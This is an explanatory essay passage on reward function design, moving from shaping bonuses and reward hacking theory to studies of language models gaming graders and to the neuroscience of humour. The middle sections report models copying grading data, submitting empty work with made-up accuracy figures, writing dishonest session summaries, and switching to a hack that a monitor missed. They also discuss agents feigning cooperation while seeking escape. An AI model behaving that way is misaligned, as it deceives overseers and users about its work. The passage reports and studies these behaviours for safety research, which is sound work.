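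They then looked at memory. In a run of 200,000 steps in which the agent again could not see distant worms, the agent with the best reward function got 745 worms per 10,000 steps, while an agent that kept track of where it had already looked got 1,153. The bonus therefore made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

Another agent's world had a dark room in which it could not tell two squares apart. With the designer's objective as its reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, and ate 138 worms per 10,000 steps. The best reward function penalised places where the agent's predictions often failed, so the agent took the long way round and ate 895, close to the maximum of 903 for any agent that avoided the room. The same reward function also worked in a world where a fan blew the agent off course. The agent ate 782 worms there, compared with 806 under the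 reward function tuned to that world and 335 under the designer's objective.

Sorg and colleagues built these worlds to expose particular weaknesses, and picked bonuses they expected to help. They also ran a fairer test, using a standard problem in which a program swings a two-jointed arm above a line. Rewarding the program for the height of the arm's tip helped at every level of detail they tried except the coarsest.

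They also conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a separate reward function. This seems right, since such an agent already gets the highest possible score from the designer's objective.

The best reward signal can also depend on how long the agent lives. *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg's 2011 dissertation, describes an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. Fishing takes much longer to learn. When the agent had up to 25,000 steps to live, the best reward functions led it to get almost all of its score from worms. From 26,000 steps onwards, it got almost all of its score from fish. A fish was equally useful at every lifespan, so knowing how useful each item was would not have been enough to choose the reward function.

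### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

A badly chosen bonus can make even a far-sighted learner behave worse. Suppose the bookkeeper gets no reward for filling in a form, but 6 for any evening spent sorting receipts, even receipts that are already in order. Sorting, filling in and posting now earns 16 over three evenings, or about 5.3 per evening. Re-sorting the same receipts every evening earns 6 per evening, so it becomes the best policy, and a bookkeeper with more foresight will see this more clearly.

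Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a type of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a number Φ (phi), called its potential, which usually says how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from one state to the next, it receives its normal reward plus

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. To see why it leaves the best policy unchanged, follow the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and discount each bonus in the usual way:

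first bonus: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

second bonus, times γ: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

third bonus, times γ²: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each positive term cancels the negative term on the next line, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

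For the bookkeeper, let γ be 0.9 and let the potential be 0 when nothing is done, 4 when the receipts are sorted and 8 when the form is filled in. Posting the form returns the potential to 0.

| Stage | Reward for the next job | Reward for comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | 0 + 3.6 − 0 = 3.6 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Receipts sorted | 0 + 7.2 − 4 = 3.2 | 1 + 3.6 − 4 = 0.6 |
| Form filled in | 10 + 0 − 8 = 2 | 1 + 7.2 − 8 = 0.2 |

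The bookkeeper who sees one evening ahead now always chooses the next job. Sorting the receipts again gives 3.6 − 4 = −0.4, so the bookkeeper gains nothing by it. The discounted total for one form is 3.6 + 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.81 × 2 = 8.1, which is also what the 10 for posting is worth on the first evening without any bonuses.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that multiplying every reward by the same positive number is safe, but that any other change may alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. The bonus of 2 for each new batch of receipts was harmless only because of the particular numbers in the example.

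Bonuses with this guarantee affect learning only temporarily. Wiewiora proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. Experience gradually replaces those starting estimates. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping bonus for opening boxes would help in the late-food experiment only if its effect lasted until there was something to eat.

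In the corridors where the agent can't see the worm, a temporary push isn't enough, because the policy that looks best under the agent's faulty model is the one that gets it stuck, and shaping doesn't change which policy looks best. The novelty bonus works because it changes the agent's goal. Sorg likewise concludes that even the best shaping bonuses are suboptimal for some agents. A designer who expects the learner to find the best policy eventually has good reason to use potentials. If the learner will never find it, a bonus that changes the goal may achieve more, but it also brings back the risk of endlessly sorted receipts.

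### Tuning rewards automatically

Trying 54,000 reward functions one by one is practical only in a tiny world. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead evolved small programs that compute intrinsic rewards, keeping those whose agents ate the most in the world of hunger and thirst. Given the same hunger and thirst inputs, the winning program did better than the best function from the earlier search because it wasn't restricted to a list of preset values. Adding as many as four meaningless inputs slowed the search relatively little. These were early results in one small world. The experimenter fixed the measure of fitness, and neither the agents nor the evolving programs could change it.

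A designer may not have thousands of lives to spend. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, tune the reward function during a single life. Their agent plans a few steps ahead, so a small change to a reward parameter changes how likely it is to choose each action. At every step, the algorithm works out which parameter changes would have made the latest action more likely and adds them to a fading record. It then updates the parameters:

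record ← β × record + gradient of the log-probability of the latest action

parameters ← parameters + α × objective reward × record

The gradient measures how much each parameter affects that probability. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades, and α sets the size of the change. If the bookkeeper happened to sort, fill in and then post, the 10 for posting would also raise the reward for sorting, because sorting would still be in the record.

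Sorg and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the parameters settle at a stable point, typically the best among similar settings but not necessarily the best overall. In the corridors with visible worms, a planner that looked six steps ahead gained nothing from tuning, because food was never more than six steps away. With a separate adjustable reward for every combination of observation and action, every planner that looked fewer steps ahead approached the best possible performance. With a handful of novelty bonuses instead, planners that looked three to five steps ahead reached that level faster, but those that looked less far ahead never did. When the researchers gave the agents a map that wrongly left out the walls between the corridors, learning took more than ten times as long, but the agents eventually reached the best performance.

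This is closer to what the 2013 commenter tried, because the reward function changes within one lifetime. But the algorithm receives the designer's objective as a separate number at every step and cannot change that number. A person copying the method would need a running measure of usefulness that did not depend on enjoyment.

By 2026 the choice of reward had become a central part of training language models. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, survey three sources of reward:

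- A separate reward model learns to predict which of two answers people, or another AI system, would prefer. The outer objective is then the annotators' judgement, which developers collect before the training starts.
- A rule checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running a program's tests. Whoever supplies the answers and tests holds the objective fixed. DeepSeek-R1 showed that this approach can substantially improve mathematical reasoning.
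- Another language model acts as a judge. Developers choose the judge and its instructions, so they hold the objective only as firmly as the judge follows it.

The separation is weaker in one method that the survey describes, where an earlier version of the model in training supplies the preferences.

Usually the model receives a reward only at the end of an answer. Process reward models instead score each step of the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues trained one on a large set of human judgements of individual steps. Others replaced those judgements with automatic estimates, completing the solution many times from a given step and counting how often the answer was right. According to Yang and colleagues, a later study found that these estimates often gave worse labels than people did, and proposed combining the two.

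The argument about potentials also applies here. Suppose a trainer uses the estimated chance of success as a potential, with a discount factor of 1, and gives the model a bonus equal to each change in it. If the potential returns to 0 after the answer, the bonuses cancel as before. If the trainer instead rewards the model with the estimate itself at every step, the model can get more reward by adding unnecessary steps. Errors in the estimate also matter, because the estimate is a proxy for being right.

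### Why evolution might reward the wrong things

Evolution faces a similar design problem, which economists have modelled without any learning algorithm. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that people want food and sex for their own sake, and not just as means to having descendants, because they lack the knowledge to work out the consequences. Evolution can easily make someone like carrots a little more, but building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effect on healthy births would be much harder.

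In their model, an animal either accepts an option, such as eating some food, or rejects it. Its true chance of success is p if it accepts and q if it rejects, where success means surviving to reproduce. The animal sees only rough signals of p and q and has to interpret both by the same rule. Success gives it a utility of 1, and evolution can attach an extra utility y to the act of accepting. If δ (delta) is the animal's own estimate of p − q, it accepts whenever y + δ is above 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y satisfies

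E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

The animal should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting really are equally good on average. If its judgement is already right in these borderline cases, the best y is 0, however valuable the food is.

In one of their examples, an animal sees p perfectly, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's signal of q is random noise between 0 and 1. When the animal thinks the two options are equal, accepting is actually better by 1/6 on average, because the animal overestimates the value of rejecting. The best extra utility for accepting is 1/3, which raises the animal's chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. A perfectly informed animal would reach about 55.6%.

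So the strength of a reward reflects how much it corrects the animal's judgement, not how useful the act is. Samuelson and Swinkels note that courtship needs no reward of its own if the animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Something vital can also have a very strong reward because the animal's opinion about it is worthless. They suggest blinking as an example, since anyone is unlikely to have good information that stopping would be wise.

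They use the same reasoning to explain temptation. A hunter may know a lot about the dangers of today's hunt but very little about whether a famine is coming. It would then help if the hunter's own judgement counted for more in the decision to hunt than in the decision to eat a steak that is already there. Evolution can produce this by making it unpleasant to see a steak and not eat it. On this account, the pull of cashews on the coffee table is useful, at least for fitness in the conditions where it evolved.

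The mathematics is sound, but its application to steaks and cashews is plausible but untested. Nobody has estimated people's errors about famine and shown that their appetites correct those errors by the right amount. The result does show that a reward isn't necessarily faulty just because it is out of proportion to the usefulness of what it rewards. The same applies to humour if it rewards an intermediate good.

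Evolution may also have favored separating what drives a choice from how the result feels. Psychologists report that people routinely overestimate how good the things they choose will be. Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* that this mismatch may solve a design problem. Adjusting an agent's utilities to its past experience can help it, but an agent that foresees those adjustments may make worse choices about the future. Separating the utility that drives choices from the utility the agent experiences reduces this conflict. This could explain why a gap like the one between wanting and liking evolved, although the model concerns choices, not brain circuits.

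Habituation and envy might have a use as well. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave simulated learners a reward made of three parts:

reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the score from the task, Q is the value the agent expected from its action, and ρ (rho) is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration levels that gave the highest total r, so the designer's objective stayed fixed while the agent's reward changed.

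Suppose r is always 5, the first two weights are 1, the third is 0, and the agent ignores the future. The first reward is 5 + 5 = 10. As the agent comes to expect more, the reward falls, and it settles at 5 when Q reaches 5. If the third weight is 1 instead and the aspiration level is 8, the first reward drops to 7 and the final one to 3.5, although the agent's circumstances are no worse.

Dubey and colleagues found that agents with these extra terms learned faster and clearly outperformed standard learners in a wide range of environments, especially where rewards were rare or conditions changed. Comparison helped by encouraging exploration. If an action earns 0 and the agent aspires to 1, the action counts as a loss, and the agent tries something else. The small penalty for hunger in the box experiment has much the same effect. But agents did worse when their aspirations were too high, and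 when many options were nearly alike, they stayed dissatisfied without doing any better.

The agents with the extra terms were also less happy, if the reward at each moment measures happiness. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and the work on wanting and liking is a good reason to doubt it. If it is roughly right, the dissatisfied agent is the better design by the designer's standard, but a person who on reflection aims for contentment could still reasonably prefer to be the happier agent.

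## How much harm does an imperfect match do?

Designers usually have to reward a proxy, because a reward function that exactly matches the real goal often gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else, which makes it hard to learn from. As *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* notes, designers tend to replace it with one that gives feedback more often. The bonuses for worm-eating agents turned out well because the experimenters could check them against the number of worms eaten. A designer who sees only the proxy may not notice when it stops tracking the real goal, even if the agent can't tamper with the proxy.

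### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy could make behaviour worse. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total discounted rewards under the two reward functions. Switching from π to π′ raises one total and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

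Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the robot also gets 1 for the bedroom but still nothing for the kitchen, no choice of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner.

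That is true only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose that each day it has a 50% chance of cleaning the attic and otherwise does nothing. It earns an average of 0.5 a day and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns 0 but is worth 1, so the pair is hackable after all.

Skalse and colleagues proved that in every standard environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same total. Potential-based bonuses, for example, keep the order the same. The result assumes that any policy is allowed, including random ones.

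The proof is short if the agent may choose a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. Two unhackable, non-trivial functions share a best policy and a worst one, and choosing between those two with different probabilities gives every expected total in between. Suppose some other policy is as good as a 60% chance of the best policy (and otherwise the worst) by the first function, but as good as an 80% chance by the second. A 70% chance of the best policy then scores higher than that policy by the first function and lower by the second, which would make the pair hackable. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so both functions rank the policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for agents that randomise afresh at each step, though that proof takes more work.

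Considering only a finite list of policies helps, but considering only policies that do almost as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies with almost no randomness, does not. For any true reward function and any finite list with at least two policies that really behave differently, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. An engineer choosing among twenty tested controllers could therefore safely use a simplified score, provided it was the right one. But most modern learning algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions gradually, so they don't choose from such a list.

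Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and the agent is very unlikely to find them. In their example of an agent learning to wash dishes, some policy might neglect the dishes and solve climate change, but nobody expects the agent to find it. So the theorem rules out a perfect guarantee without showing how much harm to expect.

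### How a good proxy goes wrong

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability in a way that is closer to what designers do. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers proxies that correlate with the true reward when the agent follows that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

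In this invented example, the bookkeeper buys a program that drafts tax forms. Its reward is the size of the refund it claims. The bookkeeper cares about the money left after the tax office checks the form and charges any penalty.

| What the program claims | Refund claimed | Money kept | Share of drafts at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few expenses | 4 | 4 | 24.975% |
| The obvious expenses | 6 | 6 | 24.975% |
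| All documented expenses | 8 | 8 | 24.975% |
| Some doubtful expenses too | 10 | 9 | 24.975% |
| Invented expenses | 20 | −10 | 0.1% |

Among the four ordinary kinds of draft, the correlation between the claim and the money kept is 0.99. Over all drafts it is 0.89, which would satisfy most designers. The untrained program earns the bookkeeper an average of 6.73 per form, but a program that maximises its reward always invents expenses and loses the bookkeeper 10 per form.

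The harm depends on how hard the program optimises. Suppose it writes several drafts and submits the one with the largest claim:

| Drafts compared | Average refund claimed | Average money kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.01 | 6.73 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 8.75 |
| 100 | 10.95 | 7.19 |
| 1,000 | 16.32 | −3.01 |

Comparing ten drafts helps the bookkeeper, because it mostly weeds out forms with missing expenses. With a thousand drafts, the program usually finds one with an invented expense. Anyone who tested the proxy with ten drafts would have had good reason to trust it. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments with the same pattern, where the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. They also cite work by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

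Learning the reward from data doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a reward model has learned from the program's early drafts. It values the four ordinary kinds correctly but wrongly gives invented expenses a value of 20. That is an error of 30, but invented expenses appear in only one draft in a thousand, so the average error is 0.03 per draft. When the model compares two random drafts, it picks the worse one about 0.2% of the time. A program trained against this model still ends up inventing expenses on every form. Both error rates were measured on the drafts the program used to write, and training changes which drafts it writes.

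A reward model can also rank everything correctly and teach very little. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes improvement arbitrarily slow because its rewards have low variance. For example, a reward model could score the ordinary drafts 9.97, 9.98, 9.99 and 10, and invented expenses −10. The order is right, but the program earns almost no extra reward for looking for missing expenses. A less accurate model with wider gaps between scores could raise the true reward faster, at least until its errors began to matter. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models teach well and others badly, so the theorem doesn't mean that accuracy is bad.

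### Reward hacking in current language models

In 2016, OpenAI researchers described a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of following the track. Language models can do something similar without any training on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put several models in text versions of small grid worlds. In one, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single rewarded tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps of the track as intended.

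However, the researchers had not told either model to complete laps. When they gave that goal to a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, its score on the intended task rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so much of what looked like gaming was probably confusion. In another environment, GPT-5-mini scored 28.09 on the reward it could observe and 13.39 on the hidden measure of safe behaviour. But the models took the same hazardous shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, so they were not exploiting the supervisor's absence.

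The training results are harder to dismiss. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they stopped exploring before they found a safe one. Prompting them to explore did not fix this, nor did assigning credit more precisely to individual steps.

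*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as searching server logs, all of which had honest solutions. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with OpenAI's o3 at 11.8%. In one run, o3 was supposed to extract certain identifiers from a large log, but instead found and copied a file of grading data that already listed them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a classifier. It read the script that would check its work, found that it never opened the classifier, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

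DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, which hacked in only 0.6% of runs. R1-Zero's higher rate suggests that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Every model hacked more often on harder versions of the tasks, and the two that had not hacked before did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs. Some of the smallest rates Thaman reports for individual task types don't seem possible with the stated sample sizes, so the large gaps are more reliable than the exact figures.

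More recent models still look for shortcuts when a problem is hard. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight models 20 problems from large software projects, three times each. Gui had removed the published fixes from the project history and blocked network access. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, in the history, deleted data or the rest of the disk. One DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, and that the benchmark's creator might have left the fix in the original copy of the project. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline and did nothing that Gui considered cheating.

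None of these attempts could succeed. The instructions Gui describes also don't forbid looking for an existing fix, and an employer would normally be pleased if an engineer found one. A trainer would count copying the fix as a hack, because the reward is supposed to teach the model to solve problems. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the study did not train any models to test it. The GPT models were not included.

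Figures from training itself are scarcer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report that accompanies the model's release, says that a monitor reading the model's internal activity detected awareness of being graded in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. For Claude Fable 5, a blog post by the company Digital Applied (2026) reports about 24% in coding environments where the risk of hacking the grader was high, and 6% for actively exploitative cases. The two models can't be compared on these figures because the environments differ, and a model that knows it is being graded can still do honest work.

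Some measures have improved. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding tasks, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction not to hack reduced the rate to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Digital Applied reports a larger change in honesty. When asked to summarise a coding session that had gone badly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 only 4.6%.

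### Does it spread?

A model that skips a difficult test might have learned only that trick, or it might have learned to do whatever earns a high score. In an early controlled study, Anthropic tested whether gaming a task could develop into more worrying behaviour. Thaman summarises two later results. Taylor and colleagues trained models on harmless-looking reward hacks, and the models then hacked in new settings and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack coding environments could go on to deceive people and sabotage work in some evaluations. Certain countermeasures reduced the effect.

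Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested directly for the broader disposition. They took versions of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. The documents for one copy said that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy said the reverse. If the model tends to do what graders reward, the first copy should write more compact loops than the second.

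That difference grew during training, while the difference between two authorities that were not graders stayed near zero. The same method also affected honesty in a test where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. Whether a late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on which it believed graders reward, honesty or finishing the task. An early version was much less affected.

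The researchers checked their method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack. The difference between copies rose from 33 percentage points to 86. The difference changed far less in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which apparently hadn't learned to hack as thoroughly. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care about the grader in general. But it comes from one training run, before any safety training, so it doesn't show how common this disposition is in released models.

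### Penalties, monitors and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to remove opportunities to exploit the grading. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code and checked each step more strictly. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models become better at finding subtle holes.

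Another option is to have a monitor look for hacks and take reward away when it finds one. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, show how this can backfire. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model returned a solution and the code that tested it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by deleting the rule against using a number twice. The monitor detected only the first trick.

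The model replaced the test most of the time when there was no penalty. Adding a penalty stopped this entirely, but the model learned to delete the rule instead in about 26% of its answers. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the hacking had stopped.

Ward and colleagues also tried encouraging the bad behaviour during training, either with a prompt or by altering the model's internal activity, and removing the encouragement afterwards. Both methods reduced hacking without eliminating it.

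Their own method leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide where in the network the model learns:

1. Add two new groups of artificial neurons to the model.
2. When the monitor flags an answer, let the model learn from it only in the second group. Let every other answer change both groups.
3. Train the first group by itself on separate problems that offer no way to cheat.
4. Delete the second group when training ends.

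Evading the monitor earns no extra reward, so the model has no incentive to learn how. Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers. Afterwards, hacking of every kind was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the researchers ignored the monitor and let every answer change both groups, about 22% of answers still contained a hack.

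They deliberately chose environments where penalties fail, so the 26% doesn't measure how often penalties fail in practice. Their method was also often worse than a penalty at teaching the intended task. In a larger test, a 32-billion-parameter model never hacked, even when a prompt told it to, but without that prompt most of the methods did about equally well.

### A field of reward function design

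Steven Byrnes, who studies how a future AI might work like a human brain, thinks researchers have neglected the reward function. In *Reward Function Design*, he urges them to look for reward functions that would not produce ruthless, power-seeking agents. Human social instincts seem to show that such functions exist, since people often care about one another.

Byrnes calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Under such a function, a penalty for lying applies only when someone detects the lie, so it also penalises getting caught. Byrnes argues that an agent will learn to avoid getting caught, and that a sufficiently capable one will eventually pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control. The second claim is a forecast, but the first has some support from the arithmetic game, where the penalised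 model switched to the trick that the monitor missed.

The alternative is a reward function that also responds to what the agent is thinking. Byrnes imagines being offered a trivial benefit in exchange for secretly killing billions of distant aliens. Most people would refuse, because the thought of the victims is unpleasant. On this account, the brain learns to recognise suffering from people who are present, then applies what it has learned to people it only thinks about, and doesn't unlearn it in their absence. Curiosity is a simpler example, since it depends on what the agent already knows. The agent in the dark room also had a reward function of this type, because it lost reward wherever its predictions often failed.

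One reader objected that no single number, however well designed, would stay safe under heavy optimisation, so reward functions can only be one part of a design that also includes training data and outside constraints. The theorem about hackable pairs supports this objection, at least if the goal is a guarantee of safety. Another reader pointed out that people learn to drive quickly because of years of experience and roads built for human drivers, not because of better reward functions. That is true, but the proposal is about what an agent will want, and learning quickly doesn't prevent an agent from wanting terrible things.

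One reader recommended existing proposals for goals that would leave an AI willing to be shut down or monitored, but conceded that the evidence comes from toy models and that the AI would have to be a true reward maximiser. Another suggested treating reward as uncertain evidence of value, much as de Font-Reaulx does. An agent that doubted its rewards would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions. A third liked the research but worried that it could also make AI systems more capable.

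Any monitor that reads the agent's thoughts will make mistakes, and once its output affects the reward, the agent can learn to think in ways the monitor misreads. Ward and colleagues avoided this by not using their monitor's output in the reward. Human compassion has the same weakness, since a person who feels bad whenever they think about a victim can stop feeling bad by thinking about something else.

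## Is humour its own reward?

The person who asked in 2013 whether humour isn't its own reward also asked what extra reinforcement could possibly increase it. These questions mix three claims. The causal claim is that amusement already strengthens whatever leads to it, so adding another reward would be useless. The functional claim is that amusement feels good because it rewards something useful, at least in evolutionary terms. The value claim is that amusement is worth having even if it leads to nothing else.

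The causal and functional claims can be true of something even when the value claim is false. For example, the agents in the worm corridors got a reward for novelty itself, and that reward helped them find food, but the experimenters placed no value on novelty.

### Does the brain treat a joke as a reward?

Mobbs and colleagues tested this in *Humor Modulates the Mesolimbic Reward Centers* (2003) by showing people funny and unfunny cartoons in a brain scanner. Allan Reiss, one of the researchers, told Hayes in *The science of humour* that they made the unfunny cartoons by spoiling funny ones, sometimes by changing a single word in the caption. The funny versions produced more activity in several regions, including the nucleus accumbens, and the signal was stronger for funnier cartoons. The scanner measured blood oxygen, so this isn't direct evidence of dopamine release.

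For *Sex differences in brain activation elicited by humor* (2005), ten women and ten men rated 70 cartoons. Both sexes found them about equally funny, but the reward regions responded more strongly in the women. Reiss suggested to Hayes that the women had expected less and were therefore more pleasantly surprised. Unfunny cartoons reduced activity in the men's reward regions and had little effect in the women's, which fits a prediction error if the men had expected more. But this explanation relies on expectations inferred from the responses it is meant to explain. When Hayes questioned it, Reiss agreed that many interpretations were possible.

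Getting a joke and enjoying it are different things. Prenger, Gilchrist and colleagues (2023), in *Establishing the Roles of the Dorsal and Ventral Striatum in Humor Comprehension*, tried to separate the two in 26 people. The participants heard 40 jokes and 40 ordinary sentences, then watched an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*. For the episode, the researchers counted the two seconds before the laugh track as getting the joke and two seconds in the middle of the laughter as enjoying it. The ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, was active during both. The dorsal striatum was clearly active only when people were getting the joke, although the evidence that it plays no part in enjoyment was weak.

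The separation between getting a joke and enjoying it is imperfect. People presumably enjoyed the jokes more than the ordinary sentences, so some of the brain activity attributed to getting them may have come from enjoyment. The laugh track also marked what a studio audience found funny in the 1990s, while the people in the scanner rated their episode only 4.9 out of 10 on average.

In *Dissociation between the processing of humorous and monetary rewards*, Chan, Hsu and Chou (2018) had 38 people do a memory task for money, a funny picture or nothing. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how much they wanted the money at 5.97, the humour at 5.08 and no reward at 2.58. The nucleus accumbens responded more to money than to humour, both before and after the reward arrived. The amygdala and midbrain responded more to humour once people saw the picture. Unlike Mobbs and colleagues, Chan and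 colleagues did not find that receiving humour activated the accumbens significantly more than receiving nothing.

So amusement involves the brain's reward system, but perhaps not in the same way as money. These results don't show reinforcement in the strict sense, which would require people to do more of whatever earned them a joke. In the memory task, people answered correctly 97% of the time for money, 96% for humour and 95% for nothing, which left almost no room for a difference in effort. Most of the imaging experiments compared funny material with neutral material, so the response could be to pleasure in general. Reiss's team had trouble finding non-humorous videos for comparison that were equally rewarding, because the children in the study preferred humour to everything else.

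Laughter may also release the brain's own opioids, and morphine, an opioid drug, increased rats' pleasure reactions to food. Manninen, Tuominen and colleagues (2017), in *Social Laughter Triggers Endogenous Opioid Release in Humans*, scanned 12 young men twice in one day, once after 30 minutes of watching comedy clips with two close friends and once after 30 minutes of sitting alone. The researchers injected a radioactive tracer that attaches to opioid receptors, so less attached tracer suggests that natural opioids have taken its place.

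The groups of friends laughed about once a minute. After the comedy, less of the tracer attached in the thalamus, the caudate nucleus and the insula, among other regions, but more attached in part of the cingulate cortex. Men with more available receptors in some regions at baseline belonged to groups that laughed more. After the comedy, the men felt more amused and calmer at the start of the scan, but the difference had disappeared by the middle.

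The men had company before only one of the scans, which may have affected the results. Manninen and colleagues tried to address this by reanalysing an earlier experiment in which audiences watched either live comedy or drama. Before and after the show, people sat against a wall with their knees bent until it hurt too much to continue. Pain tolerance rose more after comedy, which suggests that company alone was not responsible. But pain tolerance is only an indirect measure of opioids, and neither experiment could separate the effect of laughing from that of finding something funny.

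### Adding a reward from outside

Even if amusement is a reward, something else could still increase it. In *A Theory of Laughter*, Steven Byrnes cites the psychologist Robert Provine's finding that people laugh 30 times less often when alone than in company, though Byrnes doubts that the two situations are comparable. *Laughter as a Subject and a Tool for Interdisciplinary Investigations* describes how doctors made people with Parkinson's disease laugh by stimulating a region deep in the brain. So the causal claim is false if it means that nothing else can increase amusement.

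Adding a reward to an activity people already enjoy might spoil the enjoyment. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, with no certificates on offer, the children who had been promised one spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had been surprised.

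This is a problem for the simplest model of reward learning, which predicts that the child will return to the old level of drawing when the certificates stop, not fall below it. A dip can occur in the model by Dubey and colleagues, where an agent also compares each reward with what it expected. Suppose drawing is worth 5 and a certificate adds 3, so the child comes to expect 8. Without the certificate, drawing feels like 5 + (5 − 8) = 2. But the dip lasts only until the child's expectation falls back to 5. Lepper and colleagues instead proposed that the children came to see drawing as something they did for the certificate.

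A brain-imaging experiment by Kou Murayama and colleagues in 2010 found a similar effect in adults. Participants tried to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. Half of them earned money for each success in the first session, and nobody earned anything in the second. In the second session, success no longer produced a clear response in the striatum of those who had earned money, but it still did in the others. Those who had earned money also played less when left alone with the game.

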